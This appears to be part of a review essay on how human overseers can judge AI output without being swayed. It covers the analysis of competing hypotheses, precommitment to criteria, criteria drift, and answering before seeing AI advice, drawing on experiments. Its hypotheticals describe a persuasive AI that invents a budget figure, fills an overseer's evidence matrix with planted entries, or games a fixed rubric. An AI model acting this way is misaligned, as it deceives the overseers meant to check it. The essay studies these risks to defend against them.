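Counting inconsistent items can give the wrong answer even when every mark is reasonable. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI system deleted a file by accident or as sabotage. In the past, there have been nine accidents of this kind for every case of sabotage. She finds two clues, each present in 80% of sabotage cases and 40% of accidents. Within either group, finding one clue doesn't change the chance of finding the other.

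Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these percentages for each clue:

9/1 × 40/80 × 40/80 = 9/4

The odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of an accident, a probability of about 69%. In the matrix, however, she would probably mark both clues as inconsistent with an accident, since most accidents don't produce them. "Accident" then scores −2 and "sabotage" scores zero, so sabotage looks more likely.

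Heuer tells analysts to list their assumptions along with the evidence, so she could add a row for the rarity of sabotage. But sabotage still wins if she scores that row −1 against it, and only ties if she scores it −2. Heuer also suggests that analysts can write in each cell the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule requires those probabilities, but the method has no step for combining them with the starting odds.

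Analysts who follow the scoring rule also discard weak support that could add up. An item of evidence with a 90% chance of appearing under one hypothesis and a 60% chance under another is consistent with both, so it scores zero for each. Five independent items like that would together favour the first hypothesis by about 7.6 to 1.

Heuer ignores supporting evidence because anyone can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas one inconsistent fact may be enough to reject it. This reasoning works when the fact would be nearly impossible if the hypothesis were true, but most clues about a particular event are only somewhat more likely under one explanation than another.

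Evidence from a shared source causes another problem. If the overseer's second clue is just a copy of the first, the odds of an accident are 9 to 2, or about 82%, but the matrix still has two rows against an accident. On the supersonic panel, if two people repeated the pilot's claim and somebody entered each remark as a new row, "existing market" would fall to −3 and lose, and the panel would have mistaken conformity for evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

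A plain matrix also doesn't record how reliable a source is, so a timetable from an archive could get the same score as one that the AI system typed out itself. In a widely used software version, analysts rate each item's credibility and relevance, and the software adjusts the scores to match. This helps only if people can give a doubtful source the right weight.

### Early experiments

In 2008, Lehner and colleagues tested the method on 24 people divided among four conditions. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that the method reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. It didn't seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses. Some people in the comparison group may have known the method already, and with about six people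 per condition, the results could easily be due to chance.

Convertino and colleagues gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students in the same year. Confirmation bias persisted in all groups and was stronger when members started with similar beliefs, which fits the evidence that real disagreement improves discussion. Every group used ACH, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method helped.

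### Fifty intelligence analysts

Dhami and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in ACH and then used it on a test problem. The others solved the problem in their own way and had the training afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent, gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda. Dividing these figures by the population shares shows that the characteristics alone favoured the Conda and the Acanda about equally. Conda was the better answer because there were six times as many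 Conda as Acanda.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which ones were most diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
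| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts were more thorough but hardly more likely to be right. They were much better at judging which characteristics were useful, but those who judged this best were no more accurate than the others.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The experiment therefore tested the effect of teaching people ACH, and a defender could say that it didn't fairly test the procedure itself. But the analysts who ignored the scoring rule had a good reason to, since the rule discards relevant information. Dhami and colleagues also cite a report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

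The fifty analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% for the trained analysts and 154% for the others. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with training and 21 without. Karvetski and Mandel describe the trained group as less coherent and marginally less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results are therefore weak evidence that ACH does harm. They are better evidence against a large benefit, because the confidence interval for the effect on error ran from about 2 points better to 11 points worse.

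### Later experiments

The tribe problem gave analysts exact and truthful information, which they rarely have at work. Karvetski and Mandel used less certain evidence, asking 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and claims from two informants, with reliability labels ranging from "completely reliable" to "cannot be judged". Participants first translated these kinds of labels into probabilities, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers.

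Participants who used ACH came no closer to those Bayesian answers than the others did. Both groups gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and both changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The ACH group was slightly less consistent between pairs of mirror-image cases, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The ACH group had only a brief introduction to the method, with instructions at each step, so proper training might have helped them more.

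An informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should have no effect on the verdict. But in the ACH group's matrix ratings, such an informant's claim had about 32% of the effect of a claim that was certain to be true, so three of these informants could nearly cancel out one who was always right. The researchers didn't collect these ratings from the comparison group, which may have made the same mistake.

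In the earlier experiment with Irwin, participants playing the role of analysts judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their averaged judgments were less accurate afterward, and the gap grew as the researchers averaged more people's judgments. This suggests that ACH may make panels less accurate when they average their members' answers.

Karvetski and Mandel also report that Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence appeared. The result on order matters for judging AI systems because a persuader can often choose the order of its arguments.

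Maegherman and colleagues got a similar result in 2020 with 191 law students who judged whether a suspect was guilty. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias gave similar ratings of guilt, and both groups preferred questions that could clear the suspect. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In a 2024 experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university compared two hypotheses. One had more supporting evidence, but the other was better once contradictory evidence counted too. Most people who saw the hypotheses in columns, as Heuer recommends, chose the one with more supporting evidence, as did most who read the evidence as ordinary text. Most people who saw the hypotheses in rows chose the other. Participants did not have to follow the ACH procedure, and the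 layout made no difference to how well they allowed for the credibility of evidence.

The same research included 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Confirmation bias may therefore be less common among analysts than Heuer assumed. However, the evidence was marked as consistent or inconsistent in advance, so the tasks didn't test whether the analysts would have looked for contradictory evidence themselves.

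### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Arithmetic improved the fifty British analysts' probabilities more than the training did. The researchers changed each analyst's four numbers as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. If an analyst answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. These corrections reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging those of just three still gave a substantial improvement.

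Even after the correction, the typical analyst was less accurate than someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe, who would have had an average error of 13.5 points. The correction shrank inflated numbers but added no knowledge of which tribe was more likely. Averaging did add some, because larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random numbers didn't improve the rankings.

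Training in probability may also be more useful than a matrix. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which analysts gave probabilities for two hypotheses in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, but after brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did.

Coherence doesn't protect judges from a persuader, though. Five judges who all believe the same invented budget figure can each give probabilities that add up to 100%.

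### The case for keeping the matrix

Heuer's defenders can reply that accuracy isn't the only purpose of ACH. Heuer says that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, but that a matrix leaves an audit trail. Colleagues can then find the exact cell on which they disagree. This would help an AI developer who wants to know why an overseer approved an answer.

However, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so anyone who relied on the matrix as a record of their reasoning would have misunderstood it. A reader could at least notice the mismatch and ask about it, which is impossible when a judge writes down only a verdict.

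ACH may also help people think of hypotheses. The experiments with the tribes and the graffiti couldn't test this because participants were given every hypothesis in advance. In real cases, overlooking the right answer could be a worse mistake than weighing the evidence badly. In a study of 20 students, Murukannaiah and colleagues found that participants searched more thoroughly and stated more of their assumptions when they used a version of ACH that also required them to spell out their arguments than when they used ordinary ACH. It isn't clear that the additions would improve accuracy.

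Defenders also object that analysts doing real intelligence work don't get exact percentages and a short list of tribes. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should do better on a simple problem than on a messy one. That seems right for the scoring rule, which doesn't become more accurate when the evidence is vague. It is less convincing for the matrix as a memory aid, since a table should be more useful when there is more to remember. But the experiment's twelve items and four hypotheses required 48 separate judgments, far more than anyone can keep in mind, so the matrix did have a chance to help.

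### Planted evidence

Heuer's advice about deception may be the part of ACH most relevant to persuasive AI. He warns analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave none. He suggests marking how easily someone could have faked each item of evidence and who had a reason to. In the sixth step, he tells analysts to put themselves in the deceiver's position and consider motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits.

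Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised American intelligence agencies. The agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have made them consider whether India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and then whether they could expect to see any evidence if it was.

Bayes' rule shows why it is useful to ask how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Suppose an AI system has to defend the answer "exploratory research" and will produce a budget figure whether or not that answer is right. The judge is then equally likely to see the figure if the answer is right or wrong, so seeing it shouldn't change the odds. A judge who asks only whether a large research budget fits the answer will give the figure too much weight. She should ask how likely the system would be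 to show her the figure if its answer were wrong.

The experiments don't appear to have tested this advice. In the tribe problem, the captured man had taken a truth serum, and analysts were told to treat his answers as accurate. Karvetski and Mandel's informants were sometimes unreliable, but participants didn't have to detect deliberate deception. Since people gave worthless informants about a third as much weight as perfect ones, they would probably also give planted evidence too much weight, even if they suspected it was planted.

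### Matrices filled in by AI

Filling in a matrix takes time, but language models can now do much of the work. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that finds evidence for two opposing claims, marks how each item bears on both and displays the results as a matrix. In one example, an analyst compares two five-year forecasts about American dependence on Chinese magnets. Much of the evidence fits both forecasts, and the matrix makes it easier to see that neither has much support. The researchers evaluated the tool with example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that it is usable but not that it makes people more accurate.

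Language models don't consistently benefit from using such methods. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose explanations for 988 cases, including accidents and computer failures. The models answered either directly or after choosing from 12 analytic techniques, including ACH. The researchers then rated the models based on another model's comparisons of their hypotheses. When the models answered directly, their ratings spanned more than 360 points. The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, by nearly 60. Across all the models, initial strength hardly predicted who would benefit. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was due to ACH, and a better-rated set of hypotheses needn't contain the true one.

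An AI-filled matrix also gives a persuader a new way to influence a panel. If the system that defends "exploratory research" also fills in the matrix, it can enter its invented budget figure as reliable evidence and mark the timetable as irrelevant. Judges who read only the totals would miss both entries. Judges could guard against this by marking the most diagnostic items themselves, from the original documents, before they see the system's version.

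## Does fixing the criteria in advance stop judges from being talked round?

A judge who marks the evidence before she sees the AI system's matrix is using precommitment, which means recording part of her judgment before seeing material that might sway it. People can precommit to an answer or to the standards they will use to choose one.

Suppose the supersonic panel must choose between two written answers and scores each out of ten for sourcing and clarity. The answer "Existing market" cites an airline timetable but is badly written, while "Exploratory research" is very well written but cites little.

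| Answer | Sourcing | Clarity | Total if sourcing counts for 60% | Total if sourcing counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Existing market" | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| "Exploratory research" | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

"Existing market" wins only if sourcing counts for more than half of the total. A judge who already leans towards "exploratory research" can get the verdict she wants by giving clarity more weight, on the grounds that an answer nobody can follow is useless. She may not notice that she is doing this. A persuader can also give her this reason without disputing any of the scores.

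If she writes down the weights first, that can't happen. But fixed weights make no difference when one answer is better on every criterion, and they don't stop persuasion from changing the scores. If the judges believe the invented budget figure and give "exploratory research" an 8 for sourcing, it wins by 8.4 to 6.8 with sourcing at 60%. It would also win with any other weights that counted clarity at all.

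### Hiring a police chief

The best-known evidence that people change their criteria comes from hiring. In 2005, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for jobs such as police chief, some with street experience and others with formal education. Participants rated whichever credentials the male applicant had as more important for the job, although they didn't think the men and women had different strengths.

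Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, with 117 participants, tested precommitment. Some participants rated the importance of the criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and others rated them afterwards. Only those who rated the criteria afterwards favoured men. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that shifting criteria had helped to cause the discrimination. But splitting 117 people by timing and the applicant's gender leaves only about 29 in each group, which is very few for a result of this kind.

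Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the first of the 2005 experiments on a larger scale, together with part of a 2007 follow-up, in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). The original bias did not appear. Male evaluators slightly preferred women for the job of police chief, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria either. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 thought that male evaluators would discriminate against women.

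Participants who had done a similar study before tended to favour women, so some people may have recognised the experiment and overcorrected. Attitudes may also have changed since 2005.

Tierney and colleagues didn't repeat the 2005 commitment test, so their results don't directly contradict it. But they didn't find the bias that precommitment was meant to remove, so the 2005 result now looks like weak support for precommitment. Consistent with the original idea, participants who considered themselves especially objective still shifted their criteria, though this time in favour of women. If that holds up, a judge's confidence in her own objectivity is a poor reason to exempt her from precommitment.

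### Rating a study before learning what it found

Experiments in which people judge scientific studies provide better evidence. In the last experiment in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), participants read about research on whether home care or day care is better for children. Some studies assigned children to a type of care at random, and others used statistics to match children who were otherwise similar.

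People who already knew the results rejected the method that had contradicted their beliefs, but people who had to say which method was more valid before learning the results didn't show this pattern, and they changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the same effect of precommitment, but because Ebersole was one of them, this isn't independent confirmation.

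The reanalysis also tested whether people were biased by their wishes or their beliefs. In an earlier, smaller experiment, people who believed in home care but planned to use day care favoured whichever method made day care look good, which suggested wishful thinking. In Ebersole's data, such people sided with their beliefs over their wishes. A judge may therefore need protection even if she has nothing to gain from either verdict, because a prior belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never carried passengers, could be enough to bias her.

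*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,010 participants. One experiment used a study of the death penalty that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. Some participants rated the study's methods before seeing its results, judging, for instance, whether ten pairs were enough and whether the murder rate is a good measure of violent crime. Others rated the methods after reading that the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs.

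Among people who knew the results, quality ratings rose by 0.26 points for each extra point of support for the death penalty, with both measured on seven-point scales. The strongest supporters and the strongest opponents therefore differed by about 1.6 points in their ratings of the same methods. Among people who rated the methods first, the figure was −0.02, effectively zero.

Choosing thoughtful judges would not have had the same effect. In Celniker's last experiment, which used a study of political bias, people who scored higher on analytic thinking or intellectual humility were no less biased than other participants. In an earlier experiment, analytic thinkers were more biased. People who were more confident in their existing beliefs were also more biased, but only if they had already seen the results.

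Celniker and Ditto (2024) later published the four experiments as *Of preferences and priors*, so the dissertation and the article count as one body of evidence. They conclude that people's preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings, whereas in the reanalysis of Ebersole's data only beliefs mattered. Precommitment helped in both cases, so a panel can use it without settling whether preferences also bias ratings.

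### Is it biased to distrust a surprising study?

Some psychologists object that people have good reason to think less of a study when its result is implausible. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of some claim and thinks there is a 70% chance that a new study of it is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it half the time. The study then contradicts the claim. A sound study would do that with probability

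0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and an unsound one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is sound is now

(0.7 × 0.18) ÷ (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Her trust in the study should fall from 70% to 46%. If the study had agreed with her, it should have risen to 79%.

Celniker accepts that prior beliefs can reasonably affect how credible a study seems overall, but not how someone rates its particular features. That seems right for sample size, since whether ten pairs of states are enough doesn't depend on which way the murder rates come out. It is less clear for how well the researchers measured crime, since a bizarre result can be a sign of bad measurement.

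A judge of AI output can respect both points by rating the kind of evidence before she knows which answer it supports, and separately recording how plausible the conclusion is. She would probably give "a budget figure with no document attached" a low rating if she didn't yet know that it supported her favourite answer.

Committing to one judgment in advance gives only limited protection to the judgments that follow. In Celniker's last experiment, participants who had rated the methods first still found the study more credible when they learned that its results suited their politics. Compared with participants who rated the methods afterwards, their political feelings predicted credibility about three-quarters as strongly when the results favoured liberals and about half as strongly when they favoured conservatives. Rating the methods first had no significant overall effect on how much people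 changed their feelings about the two political camps. A panel should therefore also write down in advance how the ratings will combine into a verdict, because judges could otherwise leave every rating unchanged and still talk themselves into the verdict they prefer.

### Preregistration

Scientists have applied the same idea to their own work through preregistration, in which they file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Nosek (2017) describes the aim as separating predictions from postdictions, the explanations that researchers come up with after seeing the results. Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it is circular, and researchers can easily do this by accident because hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once it has happened.

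Ebersole demonstrated this by giving people a hard set of anagrams. Some predicted their performance beforehand, and others reported afterwards what they would have predicted. The advance predictions were less accurate, and the people who made them revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Those who answered afterwards mostly said they would have expected something close to their actual performance, so they had less to learn from it.

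Preregistration has spread quickly in psychology. According to Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021), almost no research psychologists preregistered their studies ten years earlier. The website AsPredicted received a few dozen preregistrations a month in late 2015 and well over a thousand a month in 2020.

Those numbers measure how popular preregistration is, not whether it works. There is more evidence on registered reports, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Editors and reviewers judge these studies by their methods, before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain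 part of the gap. Even so, a 96% success rate is hard to explain without some loosened standards or unpublished failures.

A registered report also requires researchers to give their plan to someone else. Researchers can depart from a preregistration without consequences if nobody reads it, and a judge can do the same with criteria she keeps to herself. Someone other than the judge should hold the criteria and compare them with the verdict.

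### Criteria drift

All of this assumes that judges know their criteria before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people who evaluate AI outputs often don't know theirs. They gave nine industry practitioners a tool in which a language model suggests criteria. The user edits the criteria and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool then selects the automatic checks that best match those grades.

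The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they learned what their criteria were by grading. Even those who graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging outputs.

A study of nine people working on one task can't show how common this is, or whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. But the problem is easy to see if a judge has fixed sourcing and clarity as her only criteria and then reads a clear, well-sourced answer to a different question. She shouldn't give it full marks just because relevance wasn't on her list.

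The most serious objection to precommitment is that an observer can't easily tell a judge who has learned something from one who has been talked round. Both change their criteria after reading the output and sincerely think the new ones are better.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected evaluation criteria from experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and from five language models. Each source wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then again after seeing an output. The criteria changed and became more alike the second time, because all the sources wrote criteria based on the output's features.

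Nobody in that study was trying to persuade anyone, but a persuader could use the same tendency to influence the criteria for judging their answer. If the answer is full of budget figures, the judge may make budget figures a criterion. If it never mentions airlines, she may not think to ask for a timetable.

However, the experts and lay users were not simply led by the output, since they also wrote criteria in response to its errors and gaps. The language models did not do this. Experts often wrote their criteria when they read the prompt, and these tended to concern facts and preventing misconceptions. Lay users paid more attention to usability and presentation.

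Szymanski and colleagues therefore propose bringing in different people at different stages. On the supersonic question, an aviation historian could write the factual criteria before anybody had seen an answer, and the panel could add criteria about presentation afterwards. A persuader would then have little chance to influence the factual criteria, which are the ones it would most want to change. An experiment is needed to find out whether such a panel would reach more accurate verdicts.

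### Amendments on the record

If some drift is unavoidable, a panel can at least make it visible. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system that does this for people who use language models to score large numbers of records, such as patient notes or job applications. The team began by watching 12 practitioners use a prototype. They also discovered their criteria as they worked, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

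The prototype kept a history of versions and showed what had changed between them. In Attune itself, a user who disagrees with a score can record her own before she changes any rules. Her scores accumulate into a private validation set, and after every change the system shows how closely its scores match hers. She can see at once if a new rule handles the latest case well but misplaces ten earlier ones.

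Attune also derives criteria from the records by itself, and the eight experts who tested it quickly came to trust them. This trust is convenient when the model is merely careless, but it would be dangerous if the model were steering toward a particular result. The only real check would then be the scores that users themselves had assigned.

An overseer who has to grade 200 answers from one AI system could combine these ideas as follows:

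1. She writes her factual criteria from the questions alone.
2. She grades twenty practice answers to other questions, including some with known errors, and revises her criteria as often as she likes. This is her calibration set.
3. She freezes the criteria, gives a colleague a copy and starts on the 200 answers.
4. If she then wants to change a criterion, she logs the change, the answer that prompted it and her reason.
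5. She applies the change to all 200 answers and reports the results under both versions.

If 60% of the answers pass under the frozen criteria and 75% under the amended ones, the difference of 15 percentage points is due to the amendment, and her colleague can check whether the reason for the amendment was good. He can also apply the amended criteria to the practice answers, and he has reason to doubt the amendment if an answer with a known error now passes.

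The practice answers have to come from somewhere other than the system being judged, or the judge would learn her standards from it. Fixing a rubric also carries a risk, because an AI system that trains against it can learn to satisfy its wording rather than its intent. The procedure as a whole is still a proposal. The experiments with hiring and scientific studies tested only single acts of commitment, and the work on drift involved no persuader.

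### Thresholds that AI developers publish

AI developers precommit by publishing capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. They set these before testing the model so that excitement about a new product, or pressure to release it, can't change the thresholds.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk and graded each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In August 2024, the company reported that the text output of its model GPT-4o had marginally crossed from low to medium on persuasion, by thresholds it had registered beforehand. In April 2025, it published a revised framework that no longer tracked persuasion. It said it would address the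 risk in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour and limits on the use of its products for political campaigning.

OpenAI therefore changed the criterion after results had come in, though that doesn't prove the results were the reason. A medium score never blocked a release, so OpenAI had no failed test to get around. But after the change, this barrier would no longer apply to a future model that scored high on persuasion.

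The revised framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stating this condition in advance is better than changing the requirements without explanation, because outsiders can check whether the condition has been met, though a critic could still call it a way to avoid the requirements.

Because OpenAI published its framework, anyone could compare the two versions and see that OpenAI had removed persuasion, but publication did not prevent the change. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can amend the framework, whereas researchers working under a registered report have to convince a journal before they depart from their plan.

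## Does answering first weaken the pull of an AI's advice?

Besides fixing her criteria, a judge can write down an answer before she sees what an AI system recommends. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s in judge-advisor experiments, in which a judge makes an estimate, receives someone else's estimate as advice, and then gives a final answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the usual measure of the adviser's influence, called the weight of advice:

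(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge on the supersonic panel guesses that the research programme cost $200 million. The AI system estimates $600 million, and she settles on $320 million. She has moved $120 million of the $400 million between her guess and the system's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her guess, 1 if she had adopted the system's estimate, and negative if she had moved away from it.

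People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite higher weights for advice from machines, including 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI. The weight measures how far a judge moved toward the advice, but not whether she should have. If the system invented its figure and the judge's first guess was right, even a weight of 0.3 makes her final estimate wrong by $120 million.

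Many researchers collect people's answers before showing them an AI's advice simply to measure the advice's influence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting how often people accept an AI's answer doesn't separate those who relied on it from those who already agreed. But a study can't show whether answering first made any difference unless it also includes a comparison group who saw the advice straight away.

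### Anchoring on the advice or on oneself

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. A judge who sees an estimate of $600 million before thinking about the question may start from there and adjust too little. If she has already guessed $200 million, she has her own starting point.

A person's first guess can become an anchor, as wrong first choices did in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment. Answering first may therefore help people resist bad advice, but also make them less likely to accept good advice when their first answer is wrong.

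Which effect matters more depends on how often the advice is right. Let p be the share of advice that is right, g the amount by which answering first raises accuracy when the advice is wrong, and l the amount by which it lowers accuracy when the advice is right. Answering first improves accuracy overall if

(1 − p) × g > p × l

If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the gain must be more than three times the loss.

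### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. A comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

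When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison group followed it 64% of the time, and people with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time. People with a forcing design also picked the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. But people who had no AI picked the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm.

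Overall accuracy was about the same with a forcing design (57%) as without one (56%). The gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would alone have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The averages therefore imply that people with a forcing design did roughly 5 points worse when the AI was right.

The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other. Writing down an answer may have helped only because it gave people time to think, as the 30-second wait did.

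### Experiments that vary the order

Two medical experiments compared answering first with seeing the AI's advice first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with each image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The researchers assigned the radiologists so that the two groups had similar levels of experience.

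When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On findings that experts usually agree about, the order affected accuracy as follows:

| | Saw the AI's assessment at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first raised accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. By the formula above, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings, and the radiologists who saw its assessment immediately were slightly more accurate overall than those who answered first (91% vs. 90%). With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

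The radiologists who answered first disagreed with the AI on roughly 1,400 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses but revised only 70. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so committing to an answer may have made them less inclined to check it.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to consult the AI either before or after giving their own assessment. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so this was another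 case in which resisting the adviser was usually a mistake.

The AI also anchored on the physicians. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. Lists it produced without any physician's answers included all three only 3% of the time. A judge who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep her answer from the AI until it has responded.

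Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied opinions rather than accuracy. They showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog leash, each with an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. A random half saw the summaries first, and the rest saw the reviews first. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so some summaries contradicted the reviews.

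On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People were also poor at noticing what had influenced them. The summary changed their attitude more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only about 16%.

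Both groups in this experiment had rated each product from its description before seeing either source, so the difference between them came from what they had read by the time they saw the summary. A first answer based on very little evidence may give weak protection. That is another reason for the supersonic panel to read the original documents before the AI system's account of them.

### Experiments that only record a first answer

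In three other studies, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice. These studies show how much the advice still influenced people, but not whether it would have influenced them more if they had seen it before answering.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's predictions shown. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 when the experts had only ten seconds per image, compared with 0.41 without a time limit.

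Some of that weight may come from experts correcting their own mistakes when they looked at an image again, which would bring them closer to an accurate AI even if they ignored its advice. But their estimates also shifted towards the AI's less accurate predictions, though by less, so self-correction probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The two-week gap also makes the study a weak test of commitment, because the experts may not have remembered their first estimates.

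The AI reduced the average error of the experts' estimates. It did less well on whether an image was above or below 25% tumour cells, the level needed for a certain DNA test. On that question, the experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times in 560, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29 times.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Even after answering first, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, they corrected only 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, but copying the AI every time would have given 77%.

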